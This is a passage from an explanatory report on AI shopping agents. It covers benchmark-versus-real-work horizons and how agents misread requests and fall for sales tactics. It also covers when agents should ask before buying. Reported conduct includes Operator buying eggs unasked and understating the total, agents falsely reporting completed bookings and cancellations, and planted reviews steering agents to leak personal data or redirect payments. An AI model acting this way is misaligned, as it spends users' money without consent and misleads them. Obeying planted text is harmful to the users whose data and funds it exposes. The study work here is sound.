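The gap between tests and real work looks largest when the required success rate is 80%. At that rate, Naam estimates that METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as horizons on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Google's data come from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

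Naam also estimates the 80% horizon of the leading models on September 1, 2026, at 26.7 hours. This is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google's (about 9 minutes). The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, implies horizons more than 110 times either company's internal horizon.

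Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, which favors tidy tasks over the messier ones people do at work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts, and concludes that forecasters should stop relying on such trends.

Critics have reasonably questioned the choice of index, but the conversion would have to be extremely wrong to produce a ratio of 33 by itself. They have also suggested Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. That might explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best models available, but hardly any of the 33 and 41, which compare each company's own models with its own results. Anthropic hasn't published data that would settle the question. It says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, but that figure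 includes work under human supervision, so it can't be converted into a horizon.

A more serious problem is that some of the tasks staff delegate may be impossible. A researcher might ask for an analysis of data that no longer exist, or for a fix to a fault that lies in another team's system. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, but nobody does this for requests at work. Even a small share of impossible tasks has a large effect on the 80% horizon, as this calculation with METR's average slope shows:

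| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon, compared with none | 80% horizon, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% as long | 45% as long |
| 15% | 66% as long | 20% as long |
| 20% | 55% as long | No task is short enough |

If 15% of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, this alone would account for a fivefold gap at 80% success, but the true share is unknown. Impossible tasks also matter for shopping, since people will sometimes ask for a flight that doesn't exist at the price they want. An agent that correctly reports that no such flight exists has done its job, even if a test counts the errand as a failure.

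Changes in what people delegate could also explain the slow growth Naam found. OpenAI's September report says staff were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks over time. If the four-hour tasks of October were harder than those of June, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. But staff may also have learned to avoid tasks that agents are bad at, which would make the rates overstate the improvement.

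The two kinds of horizon may also measure human time differently. METR's times are for people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, a task that counts as two hours at OpenAI might count as four or more at METR. Some of the gap would then come from how each measures time rather than from agents being worse at real work.

The 50% horizon is a better basis for comparison because impossible tasks affect it less. The estimate above for OpenAI's October tasks is a little over two hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is reportedly about a 40-hour work week, which is 18 times as long. If 10% of the tasks were impossible and newcomers needed twice as long as OpenAI's staff, the gap would shrink to about sevenfold. These adjustments are guesses, but a gap of 5 to 20 times seems more likely than one of 33 or 41. A gap that large still makes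 METR's horizons a bad guide to how much real work an agent can take over.

For web agents, even a fivefold gap would reduce a ten-minute horizon on tests to two minutes on real errands. The gap could well be smaller than it is for research, because most errands are better defined and tests on live sites already include some of the complications of real use. Nobody seems to have published success rates for the errands customers give their agents, though OpenAI and Google would be well placed to do so.

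### Checking and training on purchases

How quickly web agents improve will depend partly on how well developers can train them to shop. Reinforcement learning requires many attempts and a quick, reliable score for each one. Programming suits this because a developer can run the same task thousands of times and test the code automatically.

Some parts of shopping are just as easy to check. A flight order lists the route, date, number of bags and total price, and a program can compare each with the request. ClawBench can do this without buying anything, by capturing the order before it reaches the shop. Developers can also let agents practice on copies of shops, where wrong orders cost almost nothing. Errands are also short, so each attempt uses less computing power than a long software project.

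But shopping sites are harder for agents to practice on than code. A developer can copy a program exactly, while a copy of an airline's site will lack many of the fare rules, sold-out flights and login problems that real customers encounter. Training on the live site would take thousands of visits, which the airline might block, and the agent could never finish a purchase without paying. An agent could therefore become very good at copied checkouts and still get stuck at a real one.

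Checking whether the agent chose well is harder still. Someone who asks for comfortable walking shoes may not know for a week whether the agent picked the right pair. Returns are an unclear signal, because buyers sometimes change their minds about a good pair or keep a bad one to avoid the trouble of returning it. Developers could use people's ratings instead, but those are slower and more expensive to collect than automated checks, and a rater who sees only the order can't tell whether the shoes will fit.

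Agents will therefore probably get better at filling in forms and paying before they get better at choosing. This matters most for errands that leave nearly everything to the agent's judgment, such as booking a nice hotel near the old town, and very little for booking a particular flight at a particular price.

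## What goes wrong when an agent buys

An agent can buy the wrong thing because it misunderstood the request, compared the offers badly, was swayed by the shop's sales tactics or followed instructions that an attacker had planted on a page. It can also report that it has placed an order when it hasn't. A person who checks the final order page before payment can catch some of these errors, such as a wrong date or an unwanted extra. The page can look normal despite other errors, because it doesn't show a better offer that the agent never opened or personal details that it has already sent.

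### Misreading the request

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes how the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator in February 2025 to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but that site had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to see the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. He had logged in to the delivery services so that Operator could search them, and his accounts had saved credit cards. A few minutes later, his card app reported a purchase.

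Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. Delivery cost $7.99, service fees $4, a tip $3, priority delivery $3 and the bag 25 cents, bringing the total to $31.43. Operator then reported the total as $19.68.

Fowler had asked Operator to find eggs, but it treated this as a request to buy them and skipped the confirmation that should have caught the mistake. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the safety report for the product, lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the main protections. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and that the company was looking into why the agent occasionally didn't ask. In AARP's trial the same year, Operator did ask when the supermarket would have had to substitute a different brand of plant-based hot dogs. Confirmation prompts are weak protection against the model's mistakes if they depend on the model to trigger them.

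If Operator had shown Fowler the order page, the error would have been obvious, since there should have been no order. The price might have been harder to check. Fowler thinks Instacart's checkout screen hid some of the fees, which would explain why Operator's total was almost $12 too low. If Operator had asked him to approve $19.68, he would have been deciding on the wrong number. A person therefore needs to see the amount the shop will actually charge rather than rely on the agent's summary.

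An agent can also misread a price and make an offer look much better than it is. In another of Fowler's tests, Operator reported a $13-a-month internet plan. The page showed "-$13", meaning $13 less than the $68 Fowler was paying. Operator gave the correct full price after Fowler asked it to include taxes and fees. An order page with a monthly total would also have revealed the mistake.

Agents often guess even when they are told to ask. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 openly available models on bookings on a simulated platform. Each agent had a record of the user's preferences and a rule to take the cheapest option that met them. In some runs, the user was undecided about a requirement, and the record included an instruction to ask before booking. The agents asked in only 46% of those runs. Even with clear preferences and no pressure from the platform, they booked the cheapest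 option in 14% of runs although it broke a stated requirement, and in 9% they chose an option with an extra feature the user hadn't requested.

A person could spot some of these errors on the order page, such as a flight marked "1 stop" when the user wants a nonstop. But in 46% of Liu's situations, the agent could find the feature that mattered only by opening a separate details page, and a person looking at a short order summary might not see it either.

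An agent can misread a request in a way that is almost impossible to notice afterward. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol requests with two equally important preferences, such as a laptop with low weight and long battery life. In 45 of 50 runs, the model bought the product that was best on the first preference among those it had looked at. When the researchers swapped the order, it bought the one best on the new first preference in 41 of 50. Its explanations described whichever preference came first as the user's priority. A buyer checking the order page would see a light laptop, as requested, but no sign that the model had prioritized weight over battery life.

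### Choosing badly among offers

Someone who asks for "a good office lamp" leaves the choice to the model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studied how models make that choice. The researchers built ACES, a mock shop that shows eight products from Amazon in two rows of four, and asked a model to pick one that would suit a typical person. They did this for eight kinds of product, with 500 arrangements of each. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels, such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick" (the shop's own recommendation), so that they could separate the effect of each from the quality of the product.

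A product's position strongly affected how often models chose it. If position had no effect, a model would choose each of eight identical products 12.5% of the time. The ACES estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one about 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the second product in the top row 27% of the time and the bottom-right one less than 5%. Position affected Gemini 2.5 Flash less, and an update changed the row it chose most often from the bottom to the top.

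Labels and ratings also had large effects. This table shows how often each model would choose a product after one change, if it chose that product 10% of the time before:

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

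When Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, a product with the "Overall Pick" label could cost 92% more and sell as well as it would without the label. A shop's recommendation and ranking may contain useful information, so giving them some weight isn't necessarily a mistake, but a model that gives them this much weight lets the shop make much of the decision.

Sellers can influence the choice as well. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. On average, this raised the product's share of purchases by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised an iPhone case's share by 23.6 points.

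Telling the models to ignore a product's position hardly helped. Position and labels still mattered when the models received a plain list of product data instead of a web page, so connecting an agent directly to a shop wouldn't remove these biases. Telling a model to prioritize price made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label. These are all 2025 models, and current ones may well have different biases, but buyers can still help an agent choose by stating what matters to them.

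Agents also tend to accept the first offer they get. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which agents shopping for customers exchanged messages with agents selling for restaurants and contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The buying agents could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay, and had instructions to meet all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

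Buying agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever accepted the third. The lowest rate was for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, which accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. The offers were equally good, so taking the first did little harm here, but an agent with this habit would lose out when a better offer arrived later. If agents buy this way, a business would gain more from answering quickly than from lowering its price.

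When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers (the value of what they got minus what they paid) fell by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with the longer list contacted more unsuitable businesses, got poor offers from them early and accepted them. The agents in this experiment were messaging each other, so the exact figures probably don't apply to browsing a shop, but the next experiments show that agents tend to stop early there too.

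A person can rarely catch a bad choice on the order page. The page shows one lamp at $45, within budget and well reviewed, but not the equally good $30 lamp in the bottom row. To notice the error, the person would need to know the market already or see which alternatives the agent compared.

### Pages that steer the agent

Some shops use manipulative page designs, which researchers call dark patterns. Common examples are extras ticked by default, countdown timers that create false urgency, and fees that appear only at checkout.

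Li and colleagues tested how sales tactics affect shopping agents, using 52 tasks on nine mock marketplaces. For every task, exactly one product met all the requirements and was best on every preference. Each marketplace had a plain version and a version with eight kinds of sales tactic, and both sold the same products at the same prices. The tactics changed only what the agent saw first, what stood out and when the full cost appeared. None misstated a price or a feature. Agents using models from five families bought the best product 78.6% of the time on the plain version and 17.3% of the time on the version with the tactics.

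Sponsored placement was the most harmful tactic. On the general retail site, GPT-5.6 Sol always found the best product when no tactics were used. It found the best product 63% of the time with sponsored placement alone, 75% with ranking that favored certain products, and 83% with fees added late. The other five tactics, which included bundled extras and claims of scarcity, each lowered the rate by 10 points or less. ACES found that a "Sponsored" label made models slightly less likely to buy a product, but it held the product's position fixed. The two results are consistent because paying for a sponsored slot also moves the product to the top.

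The effect was even stronger in a catalog of 2,112 products over 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason at length, bought the best product in 90% of runs on the plain version. With the tactics, it failed in all 50 runs, each time buying something from the first page.

Liu found much smaller effects. Moving a more expensive option to the top with a sponsored label raised its share of bookings only from 11% to 12%, and a false countdown raised it to 14%. Liu's agents chose from six options with every price visible, and were explicitly told to take the cheapest suitable one. Liu didn't test which of these differences mattered. Still, a shop can hide little in a list of six, so an agent choosing among a few nonstop flights is probably safer than one shopping for a laptop.

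Better harnesses can help. Li and colleagues built one in which the model writes down the user's requirements before browsing and can use a tool to check whether it has searched enough before buying. In the large catalog, this raised the share of runs that ended in the best purchase from zero to 80%, although the test had only 15 runs. Giving the model similar advice in its instructions, without the tool, raised it to 13%. On the ordinary retail tasks, the new harness needed 2.3 times as many steps.

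Whether agents are easier to manipulate than people is less clear, because the two main comparisons disagree. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, used 600 tasks on generated sites and 100 on stored copies of real ones, and recruited 200 people for comparison. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, inserted dark patterns into 55 live consumer sites and compared five agents with 29 people. The table shows how often each group fell for the designs, with the range across agents:

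| Sites and design | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Generated sites, all designs | 60% to 79% | 31% |
| Stored real sites, all designs | 55% to 71% | 33% |
| Generated sites, extras or costs slipped into the order | 50% to 86% | 55% |
| Generated sites, false urgency | 50% to 88% | 23% |
| Live sites, all designs | 32% to 38% | 33% |
| Live sites, pre-ticked options | 63% to 87% | 56% |

Part of the disagreement may come from how Cuvin and colleagues made their generated sites. They had an agent attempt each task and used the result to make the dark pattern harder to avoid, which could have made the designs more effective against agents than against people. That doesn't explain the gap on stored copies of real sites. The people in Guo and colleagues' study were few, young and well educated, but this would more likely make people look better than average. The studies also used different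 mixes of designs, and on the live sites both agents and people avoided several of the more obvious ones. It seems safe to conclude only that agents were at least not reliably better than people at avoiding manipulation.

People and agents may fall for dark patterns for different reasons. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people relied on habit, while agents concentrated on finishing the task and neglected to protect the user. Some agents avoided a trap only because it wasn't on the shortest path to their goal.

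Newer models seem to be better at resisting these tactics. Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models and longer reasoning often made agents more vulnerable, but Li and colleagues found the opposite with models from 2026. On the retail site with all eight tactics, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 52% of the time with little reasoning and 90% with a lot. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the older finding probably shouldn't be treated as a general rule.

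An unwanted extra is usually visible on the order page, where it appears as a line in the order and increases the total. But people are bad at noticing these extras. In both comparisons, they fell for more than half of the pre-ticked or slipped-in items. They were doing the shopping themselves, so someone who only has to check a finished order might do better.

Defaults can also help the user. In Liu's test, when the user wanted an extra, pre-ticking it cut the share of bookings that left it out from 40% to 22%. When the user didn't want the extra, pre-ticking it caused an unwanted purchase in 11% of bookings. The person checking an order should therefore look for missing items as well as unwanted ones.

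The order page is much less useful against false urgency and biased ranking, because by then the countdown is gone and the product the shop promoted looks like any other. Fees added late in checkout do appear in the total, but the person can't see that another seller would have been cheaper after fees.

A check at the order page also doesn't protect personal data the agent has already sent. When Liu added two "recommended" fields to a booking form, neither of which the service needed, the share of runs in which the agent sent unnecessary details rose from 2.4% to 58%. In 24% of runs, it sent something sensitive, such as a Social Security number or a health condition. In the Boston flight booking, the agent submits the passenger form at step 22, so a check at step 28 would come too late.

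### Instructions planted by an attacker

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text on a page or in a message, and an agent that reads the text mistakes it for an instruction from its user. This is possible because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents together and has to work out which parts carry the user's authority. An attacker can put the text in a product review or a seller's description without breaking into the shop's website.

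A dark pattern is meant to make one option more attractive, and it can work on people as well as agents. A planted instruction can tell the agent to do something unrelated to the purchase, such as passing on personal information. OpenAI listed this kind of attack, called prompt injection, as a risk when it released Operator. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes OpenAI admitting that making models robust against attacks was an open research problem. It also shows an Operator safety monitor pausing the agent and asking the user to review a suspicious sentence on the screen. The sentence only offered help with any request, so this was probably a false alarm. If such warnings are common, people may start dismissing them.

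Liu measured the effect of hostile reviews on the 17 openly available models:

| What the planted review asked for | Without the review | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| Book a more expensive option | 12% | 33% |
| Send personal details to the provider | 0.7% | 41% |

Reviews that asked the agent to add an extra to the order worked only 6% of the time. Anyone can download all of these models, and many are small, so these figures are a poor estimate for the leading commercial agents.

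Commercial models also varied widely in how well they resisted manipulation in Bansal and colleagues' market, where a dishonest business could put instructions in its description. These instructions had virtually no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most manipulation but was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and the instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

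Even low success rates can matter, because an attacker can try many times. If an attack works on 1% of agents and 10,000 agents read the page, it succeeds about 100 times. Both experiments also used fixed attacks, whereas real attackers can keep changing their text until it works.

One possible defense is to filter what the agent reads. Liu tested two models with a filter that removed all reviews, promotional labels and optional form fields. The filter eliminated the planted reviews but raised the overall success rate by only 4 to 5 points, because most failures had other causes. It would also remove genuine reviews, which many shoppers want their agent to read.

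Whether a person checking the order page could spot the attack depends on what the attacker wanted. The page would show a different delivery address, an extra item or an unfamiliar seller. A hotel that costs 15% more than the best match would look like an ordinary choice. The page usually wouldn't show that personal details had been stolen, and the agent may have sent them long before reaching checkout.

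An attacker who can influence an agent's actions might also influence how it describes them. If the person sees only the agent's summary, that summary could name the right hotel while the order is for another. Order details sent directly by the shop or payment service would be harder to fake this way, although a dishonest shop could still lie.

### False reports and repeat orders

An agent's claim that it has finished a purchase is also unreliable. In Bai and colleagues' tests on altered websites, described earlier, agents claimed far more successes than they achieved. In 795 of Liu's runs, about 3% of the total, an agent reported a booking that it had never confirmed. One model, OLMo-3.1-32B, accounted for 678 of the 795. The rate for the other 16 models together was about 0.5%.

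In Liu's simulated platform, creating an order and confirming it were separate actions, and only confirming it was binding. An agent could therefore fill in everything correctly, stop at the review page and report that the booking was done. A real checkout can cause the same confusion if it shows an order summary before the final button.

False reports were more common when a platform made cancellation difficult. Liu had agents try to cancel subscriptions while the platform offered discounts, suggested a pause and asked for an exit survey. The agent failed to cancel in 440 runs, and in 184 of those (42%) it told the user that it had succeeded. A person who believed such a report would keep paying for the subscription, perhaps for months. More than half of these false reports came from the smallest model, and nine of the 17 models completed every cancellation.

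When asked to cancel, agents accepted a discount or a pause in 168 of 1,343 runs, and three models accounted for nearly all of these. When the user had also ruled out offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 runs. Apparently the three models didn't take "cancel" to mean that the user would also refuse a better deal.

Repeat orders are a plausible danger, but well-documented cases are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Bansal and colleagues' market, where the small model Qwen3-14B sometimes bought far too much, with no clear basis for its choices, and sometimes stopped before paying. Even a good model could order twice if its harness wrongly reported that a click on "Pay" had failed. Han's harness wrongly reported failures for some other clicks.

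Checking the order page before payment can't catch an agent that falsely reports a purchase, because the agent can still fail to submit a correct order. The person has to look afterward for proof from the seller or the card company. For a cancellation, that proof is a notice from the company that the subscription has ended.

A repeat order is also hard to spot on the page, because the second order looks the same as the first. If the agent has to ask before every payment, the person can spot the repeat at the second request, provided they remember approving the first. If one approval covers any number of payments, the person may find out only from the card statement.

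## When asking is worth the interruption

An agent that asked before every payment would give people a chance to catch many of these errors, but it would also interrupt them over every bottle of dish soap. A simple rule weighs what a question is expected to save against what it costs. The agent should ask when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the purchase is wrong, d is the chance that the person notices the error when asked, L is the loss the person can't recover, and c is the cost of the interruption.

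Suppose a purchase has probability p of being wrong, and a wrong purchase causes a loss of L. If the agent buys without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the interruption adds a loss of c, but the person catches a wrong purchase with probability d, so the expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Asking is therefore better exactly when p × d × L is larger than c.

### A $400 fare and a $4 refill

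Suppose an agent is about to buy a $400 nonrefundable fare. There is a 3% chance that the ticket is wrong and, if it is, a 70% chance that the person would notice when asked. Asking saves an expected 0.03 × 0.7 × $400 = $8.40. If the interruption takes half a minute of the person's time, at $30 an hour, it costs $0.25. The expected saving is more than thirty times that cost, so the agent should ask.

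Suppose the agent is reordering a $4 refill of dish soap, with a 1% chance of a mistake. Asking would save less than 3 cents on average, so the agent should buy the refill without asking. Someone who approved 50 of these refills a year would give up $12.50 worth of time to save $1.40.

The unrecoverable loss often differs from the price. It depends partly on refund and liability rules, which are covered later. If the fare were refundable and canceling cost the person only $20 in fees and trouble, asking would be worth 42 cents, barely enough to justify the interruption. The loss can also exceed the price, since a ticket for the wrong weekend might mean missing a wedding. If a wrong refill would arrive every month for a year, the loss would be $48 and asking would be worth 34 cents, so the agent should ask once, when the person sets up the order.

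Solving the rule for L gives the break-even loss, c / (p × d). When p is 1% and d is 70%, this is $0.25 / 0.007, or about $36. For a purchase with no refund, the agent should ask above that price and buy without asking below it. The break-even price rises as agents improve:

| Chance the purchase is wrong | Break-even if people notice 70% of errors | Break-even if people notice 35% |
|---|---|---|
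| 10% | $4 | $7 |
| 3% | $12 | $24 |
| 1% | $36 | $71 |
| 0.3% | $119 | $238 |
| 0.1% | $357 | $714 |

Even an agent that made one mistake in a thousand purchases should ask about the $400 fare. Any value of p is a guess for now, because there are no published error rates for customers' real purchases. The 70% is also an assumption, and the next section covers how often people actually notice mistakes.

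The last column needs some care because, under the rule, the agent asks less often when people notice fewer errors, although the purchases are no safer. If d is low because the confirmation screen is confusing, it would be better to fix the screen than to stop asking.

A dishonest seller could also exploit a fixed price threshold. If agents buy anything under $36 without asking, the seller could charge $35 several times. The agent should therefore apply the rule to the running total as well as to each purchase. Grouping purchases helps with honest orders too. Asking about one $4 item isn't worthwhile, but asking once about ten of them is worth 28 cents, provided the person reads the list.

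### When the offer may disappear

A cheap fare may sell out before the person answers, so the cost of asking includes the chance of losing the offer multiplied by how much worse the next-best one is. Suppose the next-cheapest flight costs $60 more. If there is a 10% chance of losing the fare while the agent waits, the question costs $6.25 in total, which is still less than the $8.40 it is worth. At 20%, it costs $12.25, and the agent should buy at once if the person has allowed that. The chance of losing the fare depends on the airline and on how quickly the person replies, which will take hours if they are asleep.

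Shops can exploit this by making an offer seem about to disappear. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested how sixteen models and fifteen people responded to changes in an offer. When the product information didn't address the shopper's main concern, a low-stock notice made people more cautious. When the models' instructions gave them the most freedom, the same notice made them more willing to buy, by 12 percentage points on average and up to 40 for one model. An agent should estimate the risk of losing an offer from how often similar offers have really disappeared, and give little weight to a countdown on the page.

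### Value of information

In decision theory, the value of information is the most that someone should pay to learn something before making a choice. Information has value only if it could change that choice. If an agent asks "Shall I buy this?" and the person says yes, the agent does what it would have done anyway. Asking helps only when the person correctly says no, which happens with probability p × d and saves L. The value of the information is therefore p × d × L, and c is the cost of getting it. The idea dates to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and Ronald Howard in 1966.

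*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to software that interrupts people. It described LookOut, a program Horvitz worked on at Microsoft, which read a user's email and estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each outcome a value that reflected, for example, the annoyance of an unwanted appointment, and the program chose the option with the highest expected value. This produced two thresholds, so LookOut did nothing when the chance was below both, asked when it was between them, and acted when it was above both. Users could also set the thresholds themselves.

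The upper threshold is equivalent to the purchase rule. An agent would have to be more than 99.9% sure it was right to buy the $400 fare without asking, but only 91% sure to buy the $4 refill. An instruction to "ask if you are less than 95% sure" would therefore be too lax for the fare, because an agent that was 97% sure would buy it without asking.

Horvitz also found that the best moment to offer help depended on how long the user needed to read the message, so LookOut waited before interrupting. How disruptive an interruption is depends on what the person is doing. In *Bayesphone*, a project on phone calls, users stated how many dollars they would pay to avoid a ringing phone at more and less disruptive times. If someone would pay $5 to avoid an interruption during a meeting, the break-even price at a 1% error rate rises from $36 to about $714. The agent could often wait until the meeting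 ends.

### Agents that decide when to ask

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into language-model agents. The model estimates how much the answer to each possible question would improve its final choice, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In one test, the agent saw which flights a person chose in five earlier rounds and had to predict which of three new flights they would prefer. In another, the researchers removed details such as size and color from shopping requests. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

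The model did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. In a guessing game with the highest penalty per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing would have scored 0. The model probably overestimated what its questions were worth. This could be a problem for shopping agents too, since they would have to estimate p themselves or get it from somewhere else.

An agent can also act first and let the person correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REVOIR that includes this option and was tested on ambiguous questions with a simulated user. When the user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. For a shopping agent, this supports putting a likely product in the cart and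 letting the person swap it, but not paying for a nonrefundable ticket, because the correction would come too late.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, without consistently giving better answers. The models seemed to use the extra effort to work out an answer rather than to check whether they had understood the request.

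Agents are also bad at telling which questions matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles. Some of the facts were known only to a simulated operator, and a solver calculated which of these would change the best plan. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't. In a candy-making task, for example, the true price of glucose syrup lowered the profit but left the best recipe unchanged, so asking about it was pointless. Similarly, a shopping agent gains nothing by asking about a baggage fee that every airline charges.

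People's answers can also be unhelpful. After a wrong plan, 43% of the human operators' replies left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated operator. A person who rejects an order may just say "no, not that one". Tests that rely on simulated users, including those of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, may therefore make questions and corrections look more useful than they are.

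### Preferences the person never stated

Someone may want an agent to ask even when a mistake seems unlikely, because they know things they never told it. They may have stopped liking a brand, or a trip they're booking may depend on a friend who has just fallen ill. *EComAgentBench* (2026) builds this into its tests by dividing a shopper's needs between the request, a saved profile and answers to follow-up questions. The shopping agent in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) must rate how likely it is to be guessing at an unstated preference, and ask if the rating is too high.

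This argument mostly fits the rule, but it implies that most tests underestimate p because they compare a purchase only with the request as written. If an agent misreads 1% of requests and another 4% of its purchases conflict with something the person never mentioned, p is 5% and the break-even price falls from $36 to about $7.

Information that only the person has also limits how far the break-even price can rise. Suppose future agents never misread a request, but one purchase in 200 still conflicts with something only the person knows. The break-even price then can't go above $71. Agents could make that limit matter less by learning from past orders, which should work well for groceries but less well for a gift or a holiday.

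### Consent to spend

If an agent correctly predicts that its user would like a $15 umbrella and buys it, the expected loss is close to zero. Many people would still object because it is their money and they hadn't agreed to spend it. Likewise, Operator would have overstepped by buying Geoffrey Fowler's eggs even if they had been a bargain.

Shimizu and colleagues tried to measure when people want an agent to ask before buying. Fifteen participants imagined being a particular shopper buying clothing or booking a hotel room, and chose between "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically". In the most favorable version of each purchase, the offer suited the shopper, answered their main concern, had a normal price and came with free cancellation or 30 days to return the item. Even then, participants chose "buy automatically" in only 26 of 63 judgments. They chose "confirm first" in 33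 and "don't buy" in 4.

This may show that people care about consent for its own sake, but the expected-loss rule could also explain much of it. Return shipping for clothing cost about $8. With d at 70% and c at $0.25, a question about an $8 loss is worth asking if the agent is wrong more than 4.5% of the time, and many people would expect a new shopping agent to be wrong at least that often. The study also had few participants, who were playing a role and often disagreed. Two of them had co-written the study, although leaving them out hardly changes the result.

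Consent given in advance seems to be enough when the instruction is specific and the person can easily withdraw it. Someone who says "reorder this coffee every month for up to $15" has agreed to each order, and asking again adds nothing. "Buy whatever I need" is much weaker consent, because the person can't foresee what they are agreeing to.

A spending limit also doesn't necessarily mean the shopper consents to every purchase below it. In Shimizu and colleagues' study, models whose instructions gave them some freedom were about as likely to buy when the price was 90% of the shopper's limit as when it was 12%. They almost never went over the limit, but they treated it as permission to spend any amount up to it. Someone who asks for a flight under $400 may still want to see a $389 ticket before paying.

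People seem reluctant to give an agent permission in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had requested. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

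Those rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, a person approved 133 at the time, so the rules themselves caused little of the damage. The groups' interfaces differed in several ways, so Yan's experiment can't show why people who had set rules approved more. But it is a reason to doubt that "ask" rules protect people by themselves.

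People already let human assistants spend money without approving each purchase, but rarely on the first day and without instructions. An assistant earns more freedom by making good choices, can explain a strange purchase, and has a job to lose. An agent could earn trust in a similar way. Shimizu and colleagues' simple statistical model used 30 to 40 of a person's own judgments to predict whether that person would allow an automatic purchase, with a median accuracy of 79%. That is good enough to suggest rules for the person to approve, but an agent that is wrong about permission one time in five shouldn't rely on its predictions to spend money.

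Constant questions would also defeat the purpose of delegating. A person who has to approve every cookie notice and seat choice might as well book the flight themselves, and someone who sees too many prompts may stop reading them. Asking selectively can avoid much of this. Shimizu and colleagues added a separate model that required confirmation only when the product information failed to address the shopper's concern. In their test, it stopped every automatic purchase based on weak information and required 181 confirmations, compared with 657 under a policy of always asking. The scenarios were artificial and made the missing information fairly easy to spot, so the check would probably do worse on real shop pages.

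The agent needs the user's consent to make a purchase, and the expected-loss rule determines when it should still check a purchase the user has already permitted. It should ask about the umbrella, however cheap it is, because the user hasn't consented to that purchase, but it can reorder the coffee without asking.

### Someone to answer for the choice

A confirmation also creates a record that a particular person approved a particular order. Without that record, it may be unclear whether the buyer, the shop or the agent's developer is responsible for a bad purchase. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that payment protocols sign the transaction but not the decision that led to it. When an agent decides to buy, its own record may be the only evidence of the terms the shop displayed, so if the final charge is over budget, the buyer may have no independent way to prove what the agent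 saw.

But approval is a weak basis for responsibility if the person couldn't check what they were approving. If Fowler had approved Operator's reported total of $19.68, it would have been unfair to hold him responsible for the actual $31.43. A company could also use a confirmation button mainly to shift blame onto its customers. And people can be responsible for purchases they didn't approve one by one, as an employer often is for an assistant's orders.

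Saving a copy of the offer and its terms would probably do more for accountability than asking the user an extra question, and it wouldn't interrupt anyone. A confirmation is still useful if it shows the actual order. Who pays when something goes wrong depends on the law and the payment service.

### Asking early and asking late

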